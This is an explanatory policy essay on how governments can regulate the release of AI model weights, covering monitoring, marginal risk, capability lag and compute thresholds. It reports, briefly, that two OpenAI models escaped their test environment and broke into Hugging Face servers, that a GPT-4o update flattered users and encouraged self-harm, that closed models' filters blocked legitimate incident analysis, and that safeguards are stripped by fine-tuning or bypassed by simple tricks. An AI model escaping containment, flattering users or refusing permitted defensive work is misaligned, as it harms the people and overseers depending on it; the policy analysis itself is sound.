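# Government policy tools for the release of AI model weights

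## What it means to release model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Such a model is usually called an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its licensed partners.

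Governments take an interest in this choice for two conflicting reasons. Publishing weights gives a powerful technology to people who could never have paid to build it, but nobody can take the weights back if the release turns out to be a mistake. The tools that governments have used or considered include monitoring, mandatory testing, export controls, liability rules and public funding.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

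A language model turns text into numbers, applies a very long series of multiplications and additions to them, and turns the result into a prediction of what text comes next. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers, and they start out arbitrary. During training, the developer's software compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across a vast collection of documents.

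Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The result is a file. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), and fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

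Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each request takes very little computation compared with training, although a model as large as Kimi K3 still needs a server full of specialised chips. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a small set of examples, and it changes the weights. A law firm can fine-tune a general model for drafting, for example, or a university can adapt one to a minority language. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove it with further training.

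### From hosted access to full release

Developers can do more than withhold weights or release them to everyone. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds downloads limited to approved users.

| Form of release | What the user can do | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send requests through a website or a programming interface (API) | The developer | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 |
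| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model further, on the developer's machines | The developer | GPT-5 |
| Download for approved users | Run and change the model on their own machines, after vetting | The developer and approved users | An option for models of intermediate risk |
| Open weights under a licence | Download, run and change the model within the licence's terms | Anyone | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |
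| Full release with data and code | The same, and also study or repeat the training | Anyone | Apertus |

The third column matters most for safety. A customer with hosted fine-tuning can sometimes remove a model's safeguards through training, as Tse and colleagues concede, but the developer can still close the account. When approved users can download the weights, any one of them can make the release public by passing the file on.

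A developer can also move along the scale over time, which is known as staged release. The Chinese company Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework and so was helping to assess its own release.

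### Why open-weight is not open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires more of AI systems. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release training data that it cannot share.

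Well-known open releases tend to fail on the data requirement. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe. The releases therefore fail the newer test, although Mozilla prints beside this result the ten criteria of the older definition for software, which do not mention training data. Other releases share more. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how open they are, contrasts Meta's Llama, which is open in little except its weights, with the much more open OLMo from the research lab AllenAI.

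A developer can release a model's weights and still restrict their use through a licence. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot therefore calls the model "open weight", never "open source", and Willison credits it for this. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first report carry licences that the Initiative approves, but the licence alone does not make them open source AI.

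In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) introduced four non-binding labels to try to clarify the vocabulary. "Open Source AI with Open Data" means that everything is released, including the full training data. "Open Source AI" may leave out only data that the developer cannot legally or technically share. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the labels, acknowledges that this rule is stricter than its own. "Open Weights AI" means weights and running code under an unrestricted licence, and "Weights Available AI" means the same files under a licence with restrictions. Kimi K3 qualifies only as "Weights Available AI".

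People commonly call both of these open-weight, and this looser usage is probably better for questions of safety, because a licence restrains only people whom the developer can find and sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence. The finer distinctions still matter to legislators, because a law that favours "open source" models could cover most popular releases or almost none, depending on which definition its drafters meant.

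### What changes at the moment of download

While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can screen what users type and what the model answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Very few of these controls still work once someone has downloaded the weights, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The filters are separate programs, so even if the developer publishes them alongside the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave them off. Monitoring stops because the model runs on computers that the developer cannot see.

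The developer also can't withdraw the weights after releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone install it. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but someone determined will find another copy.

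The weights do retain the effects of the model's training, including its training to refuse, but this is weak protection. Researchers have shown many times that a modest amount of further training removes refusals at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and that fine-tuning for innocent purposes can accidentally weaken them. Research on safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning is active, with mixed results so far.

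Cleverly worded prompts can also get past the safeguards on closed models, and the size of open-weight models can be an obstacle to misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest ones take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But attackers do not each have to do this work alone, which weakens the argument.

Ordinary users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one capable team can do it and share the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

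### What open weights are good for

The clearest recent example of the value of local and private use comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of its servers, and its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models through APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log's attack commands resembled a real attack. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

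Research on how models work is a second benefit. Much of it requires access to the weights and the activity inside the model, which an API does not expose. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the frontier. But James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), argues that without the training data nobody can study, for instance, how those data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. He calls releasing weights without data "open distribution".

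In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. List prices probably understate the cost of using open models slightly. In Mozilla's developer survey, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which 27% named. Mozilla also found that 51% of developers had put open models into production, compared with 63% for closed ones.

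Open weights also let firms compete to serve the same model. When Kimi K3 came out, Willison counted seven providers selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, the model's developer. Customers could therefore switch providers immediately, but competition had done little to lower the price in those first days.

A firm that has downloaded its model can keep running it if the supplier withdraws the service, raises the price or goes out of business. Customers of a closed model lack this independence. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, and customers had no copy to run instead.

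### What can go wrong

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because a model that helps defenders find security flaws also helps attackers find them. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, is poor evidence against open weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), an essay against restrictions, identifies the intruders as two OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment. OpenAI's control over its closed models did not prevent the attack, and an open-weight model helped investigate it.

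The concern about biological weapons is that a model could help novices develop them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. If an open-weight model had the same ability, someone could remove its safeguards and keep the ability. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested for this by fine-tuning the models for harm, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is reassuring about those models but is only weak evidence about more capable successors.

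Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These generators take far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so rules that cover only frontier models would miss them.

A model can also have a bias or weakness that nobody noticed before release. Products built on it inherit the flaw, and many products are built on popular models. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. How much any of these dangers should count against a particular release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible, and on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

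### Where a government can act

A government can intervene at six points: training, evaluation, publication, hosting, deployment and use. Few organisations have the computing power to train a leading model, and a government can ask them to report their projects or meet conditions. At evaluation, it can require tests or run its own. Tests of an open-weight model need to include versions that the testers have deliberately fine-tuned for harm, since attackers will do the same. Publication is the last point at which one company controls every copy. A government can ask for notice, as the US administration had begun to do by August 2026 according to Stanford HAI, or it can demand a delay, a narrower release or no release.

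After a model's weights are published, a government has to deal with many more parties, some of them abroad. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down models that someone has modified for abuse. Companies that deploy a model for paying customers, like the seven that sold access to Kimi K3, can restore the filters, identity checks and monitoring that the original developer lost, but only for their own customers. Governments can prosecute people who use any model to do harm, and can also protect the likely targets, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

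## Monitoring and the test of added risk

A government that only monitors open-weight models leaves every developer free to publish them. It gathers evidence about what the models can do, decides in advance which findings would cause concern, and keeps stronger measures in reserve. Whether this approach is prudent or too slow depends on how much danger each release adds and how long officials have before open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

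### Restrict, monitor or promote

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* contains the fullest plan for such monitoring. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the report on 30 July 2024, nine months after President Biden commissioned it in an executive order. "Dual-use foundation model" was the order's term for a general-purpose model with tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public safety. NTIA weighed three options in the chapter *Policy Approaches*.

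The government could restrict the release of weights by banning publication for some classes of model, controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive weights, or making developers widen access in stages. Supporters told NTIA that this would make it harder to misuse a model trained on biological data, and would stop rival countries from building on American work. But restrictions would also hamper research, including safety research, and might drive investment and talent abroad. The danger would remain if other countries that can build such models kept publishing them. A rule based on model size would also miss small but harmful image generators. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, which other lawyers dispute.

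Monitoring would let the government keep the benefits of open models while it built up staff and knowledge. NTIA conceded that this costs money in many departments, that reporting duties burden small companies most, and that a badly run programme could use up its budget without reducing risk much.

The government could also leave open models alone, or promote them with subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and help small firms and universities. It would also leave officials less able to foresee or respond to new risks.

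NTIA recommended monitoring, along with some promotion of open weights, because it found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions in 2024, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions permanently (chapter *Recommendations*). It also argued that a ban would cut off evidence, since outsiders learn a lot about models by examining released ones.

This is a reasonable argument for 2024, but NTIA acknowledged that proof a model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after someone has released it. Officials could then restrict later models but not that one. NTIA's workaround was to monitor closed models for early warning.

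### Collect, compare, act

NTIA's cycle begins with collecting evidence. Government testers or independent auditors examine the best closed models, because what a closed model can do today is a good guide to what an open-weight model will be able to do later. If companies don't cooperate, the government can compel them where it has the authority. Officials also track conditions outside the models, such as how many people use a system and how easily someone could buy the materials for a weapon.

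They then compare the evidence with thresholds. For every risk they keep a file that names one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and the responses they would consider if an indicator crossed its threshold. Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents anyone from quietly moving it when a popular model is about to cross it. NTIA warned against basing thresholds on model size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the order's definition, but on a number of benchmarks it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did meet it.

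Officials also estimate the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight ones. NTIA called this the "policymaking runway". It is the time officials have to write a rule before the capability appears in open-weight models.

The government acts only when the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. It could then forbid publication of the weights but allow hosted access, or in an extreme case forbid both. It could also order hosting sites to take files down. But NTIA thought other measures would often be the most effective, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters against fraudulent email.

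An appendix to the report works through one case: AI increases the number of people who could build a weapon. The indicators are how much training a person still needs when a model helps, and where that person can get the materials. Testers would estimate the first by trying to get such help from the most advanced open and closed models, with experts in the relevant science judging the answers. NTIA then set out possible responses in a grid, which in slightly shortened form looks like this:

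| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
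| Specialist supplier, light legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on hosted fine-tuning of closed models, for example with biological data. If someone with a master's degree could build a weapon from supplies that no law restricts, officials would consider limits on the models or the supplies.

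NTIA offered the grid only to show how such a decision might work. It leaves a lot open, since most cells list alternatives and the agency in charge may recommend none of them. Crossing a threshold starts a discussion rather than automatically stopping a release, and a developer could not use the grid to predict what would happen to its model.

### What governments have built

NTIA wrote in 2024 that the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It counted on the executive order, which made some developers report their safety test results, and on the new US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2025, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the standards agency NIST.

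CAISI now tests notable open-weight models after their release, including Chinese ones. It tested GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, on mathematics, software engineering, scientific knowledge and hacking. CAISI judged that the model was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American ones. In September 2026 it published an assessment of the successor, GLM-5.3.

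Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* This lag is very nearly the runway that NTIA had asked the US government to measure.

Both countries have therefore built much of the collecting step, at least for hacking, but the rest of the cycle is harder to find. Neither government appears to have published risk cases with thresholds and responses attached, although classified versions may exist. AISI concludes from its July results that organisations should improve their basic security and use AI for defence. It does not specify a length of lag or a level of ability at which the British government would do something else.

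The United States has started to build one response that doesn't involve model weights. Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July 2026, is a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on the drawbacks and benefits of holding models back, notes that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly people fix the flaws.

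### Marginal risk and its baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

The second term is the baseline, and most disagreements about marginal risk are about what belongs in it. It includes textbooks, search engines, older open-weight models, and closed models to the extent that people can misuse them. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that the risk of an open model makes sense only in comparison with its substitutes. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well.

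If the baseline is too low, the test counts things people could do anyway as risk added by the model, but a baseline that is too high can miss a real change. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 made strong abilities of the same kind available to anyone with the hardware. If the baseline were simply "what AI can already do", GLM-5.3 would have added nothing, even though it gave these abilities to people outside that selected group.

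In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against the Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, so their results call for some caution. But other testers have also met little resistance from open-weight models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, AISI just asked again a few times. The right baseline for judging added risk seems to be what a would-be attacker can actually obtain, which is often less than what exists.

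The baseline also changes as other developers release models. When Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost four weeks. Kimi scores higher on the general index that Raschka (2026) uses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, with 337 points to Ergo's 323. So Ergo gave malicious users no more general ability than they already had. It might still be better at a particular dangerous task, which a general index would not reveal. If Amazon had published first, Ergo's marginal risk would have been higher, even though the model would have been the same.

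### When small increments add up

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, raises an objection to the whole approach. Even if each release adds an acceptably small risk, the total over many releases can reach a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

Suppose that each release raises the expected harm from misuse by 8% over the level before it, and that regulators allow any increase under 10%. Every release passes, because each is compared with a baseline that includes the earlier releases. After ten releases, the expected harm is 1.08 to the power of ten, or about 2.16, times its original level.

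Defenders of the marginal test can reply that it still addresses the decision a regulator faces at the time. Refusing the tenth release would have avoided the harm it added, but the first nine would have remained in circulation and harm would still have been 2.00 times its original level. This reply seems right for a decision about one model, but it doesn't help someone who would have preferred to stop at the third release.

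A regulator could compare each new model with those available at a fixed date, such as the start of 2025, as well as with last month's models. This would show how much risk has accumulated across releases. But the tenth developer to release a model would then be held responsible for risk added by the first nine, and if some of those nine were abroad, blocking the tenth would mostly shift users to foreign models.

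Another reply is that the 8% steps leave out adaptation. Software companies fix flaws, and DNA suppliers can start to screen their orders. The total may therefore rise more slowly than the steps suggest, or even fall, but only if someone puts such defences in place.

The best answer is probably already in NTIA's grid, which records the total level of risk rather than the amount each model adds. An official using it asks who could now build a weapon, regardless of whether one model or ten made that possible. A government could then use marginal risk to decide whether stopping a particular release would help, and total risk to decide whether the public needs more protection of any kind. If the total is alarming but the next release adds almost nothing, controls on materials would do more good than a ban on the model.

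Marginal risk also depends on the scale of the decision. When a legislature writes a rule for all future releases, the marginal risk is the sum of the risks added by every release the rule can affect. Bengio and colleagues' objection is strongest against a government that assesses only one model at a time. It also shows why the missing thresholds matter, because without them nobody is responsible for noticing the total risk.

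### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Marginal risk depends on what will soon be available anyway, so estimates of the capability lag have become central to the debate. Current estimates range from about three months to seven or more.

AISI's July figure comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that require more than ten years of experience in cybersecurity. The second uses simulated computer networks that the model must attack without help. The best-known of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

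Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability and has a separate version for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on the hacking version, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that estimate beside earlier ones for general ability. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The Decoder reports on a Lyptus Research study that rates models by how long their hardest hacking tasks would take a person.

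| Source and date | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research in The Decoder, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January on its general index | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 93 days |

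Part of the spread comes from what each test measures. Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and Epoch AI's two figures differ in the same direction, although they date from different months. Task length also matters. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the longer test "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. Much of AISI's range therefore reflects the difference between answering a hard question and keeping a long attack going. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

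The measured lag of open-weight models also seems to depend on whether the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests, intentionally or not, in which case the public-test figures understate the lag.

Raschka's figure for the lag depends on the day he measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A single reading can mislead because the lag grows by a day every day and drops whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

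All these estimates are measured from the public release of a closed model. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government that can test those private models gets more warning than the table shows. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the warning time, since its staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

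It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so its July estimate was clearly lower. In December 2026, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the gap had broadly held since then. Epoch AI's general figure rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Comparisons over several years are even harder, because old tests become too easy to show differences between new models. To place Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis went back to four benchmarks from that period.

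Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three of AISI's new simulated networks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

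The lag is also short compared with the time a government study takes. NTIA took nine months to answer the question in the executive order. If officials began a similar study on the day a closed model showed a worrying new ability, an open-weight equivalent would be out before they finished, given most of the lags in the table. This is the strongest practical reason to set thresholds and prepare responses in advance.

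### What a few months are worth

An example with invented figures shows how the lag limits the value of a restriction. Suppose an American lab wants to publish the weights of a model that finds software flaws as well as the best closed models do. Attackers would use it to cause an extra $40 million of damage a month, and defenders who have no other access to such a model would use it to prevent $25 million a month. The net cost of release would be $15 million a month.

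The government forbids the release. Five months later, a lab in another country publishes an equivalent model, giving attackers and defenders what they would have had without the restriction. At $15 million a month, the restriction has prevented $75 million of net damage. An official who forgot about the foreign lab and assumed the restriction would work for two years would have expected it to prevent 24 × $15 million, or $360 million.

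With AISI's range of four to seven months, the restriction is worth between $60 million and $105 million. If it costs the lab and its customers $100 million in lost business, it is worthwhile only near the top of that range.

The result changes if defenders use the delay to repair flaws. Suppose selected companies with hosted access repair enough of them during the five months to cut the later damage by a fifth, compared with a world where attackers got the model on the same day. That saves $8 million a month, or $96 million over the following year, which is more than the delay itself was worth. There is some evidence for this kind of benefit. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that about five months passed between its announcement and their analysis of GLM-5.3. However, they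 count flaws found, and finding a flaw protects users only after someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

A restriction can also increase total damage. If the defenders without access would have prevented $45 million of damage a month, five months of restriction would have increased total damage by $25 million. So a regulator needs to know whom the restriction delays and for how long.

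### Whom a restriction delays

Commey builds a mathematical model around this question, with three groups of people. If a lab withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't do this, and act only when access is easy. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and security teams, many with little money.

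The lab has four choices. It can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with default safeguards, or publish with almost none. Commey scores each choice by its total effect on welfare, W:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits at time t, such as privacy, competition and local control. H is the flow of harm, which includes opportunistic misuse and grows as sophisticated adversaries gain on defenders. The term e^(−ρt) gives later effects less weight. With Commey's rate of 0.35, an effect one year away counts for about 70% of an immediate one. The integral adds up the weighted effects over all future time. I is a one-off penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall published weights.

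Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute after a random wait, which on average is one divided by the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's starting rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries (λS) and 0.70 a year for defenders (λD), so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. If adversaries are faster, as here, restriction gives them more discounted time with the capability than it gives defenders, which is the opposite of its purpose.

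The same rates show whom a release would help most. If a model adds usefulness q to a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, then by time t publication has given the group an expected extra capability of

q × e^(−λt)

The exponential is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication gives adversaries 0.39 units at one year and defenders 0.50. Opportunistic attackers, whose rate of finding substitutes is close to zero, gain nearly the full unit. Release therefore most helps those with the fewest alternatives, such as small hospitals' security teams and amateur extortionists. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, adversaries gain more from publication. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much.

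In a simplified version, where harm rises in a straight line, Commey finds the rate of adversary substitution above which publication beats control:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is the amount by which publication falls short of control if adversaries never find a substitute, divided by the most that publication could gain relative to control if they found one immediately. If θ is one half, the threshold equals ρ, or 0.35 a year, and publication is better whenever adversaries would wait less than about 2.9 years on average for a substitute. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are so large that control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute.

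A head start for defenders works only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's starting values, selected defenders need about five months on average to deploy it. By the paper's formula, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with about 9% for two weeks, the length Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts for any real model, but they suggest that a short delay does little unless defenders are ready to act.

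In the full model, with the starting values, a head start of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third, and release with almost no safeguards comes last. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as advice, since it lies close to the two-year maximum the model allows. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the ranges of the inputs, and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. The paper does not settle which policy is best and is more useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

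The most important of these facts is how many defenders a restriction shuts out. Hugging Face's staff could not use closed models after the July break-in, but they had GLM-5.2 as a substitute. A defender without the hardware or skill to run such a model would have had no alternative.

The case for release looks strongest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because control then takes tools away from defenders without making the state less capable. Even then, with Commey's starting values for irreversible loss, release is better only if its yearly gains to defenders and other users exceed the added opportunistic misuse by about 0.13 units.

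In Commey's simplified model, a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, and in the basic version everyone can use published weights at once. But most small defenders do not own the 64 or more specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. Commey did not estimate the rates from data because nobody has the data. The capability lag cannot replace these rates because it measures when a model appears, not when a particular group can use it. The quantities Commey lists as unmeasured include the time adversaries and defenders need to find a substitute, the harm from people who attack only when access is easy, and how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work.

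## Compute thresholds

NTIA wanted officials to judge models by what they can do, but lawmakers who wrote binding rules have mostly started with training compute, which is easier to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

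### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because a run that costs millions of dollars needs a detailed plan. Test results aren't available until there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main run starts that it will cross a compute threshold. Such runs usually last two to four months. A government that learns of a planned open-weight model before the run starts therefore has some time to prepare before anyone can download it.

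Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, excluding salaries and experiments. A threshold at either level would therefore exempt most university groups and start-ups. Cloud computing providers can help verify a developer's reported compute without seeing the model or its data.

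Compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these steps is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

### Two models on either side of the line

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

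C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each active parameter takes part in per token. One multiplication and one addition happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations happen while the software works out how to correct the weights.

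Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, which can be roughly checked against the hardware. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, which is within the usual range, the run would have taken about 67 days.

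DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has 671 billion parameters. But it is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts that sends each token through only a few of them, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's is a third of it. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give an incorrect figure of 6.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the threshold.

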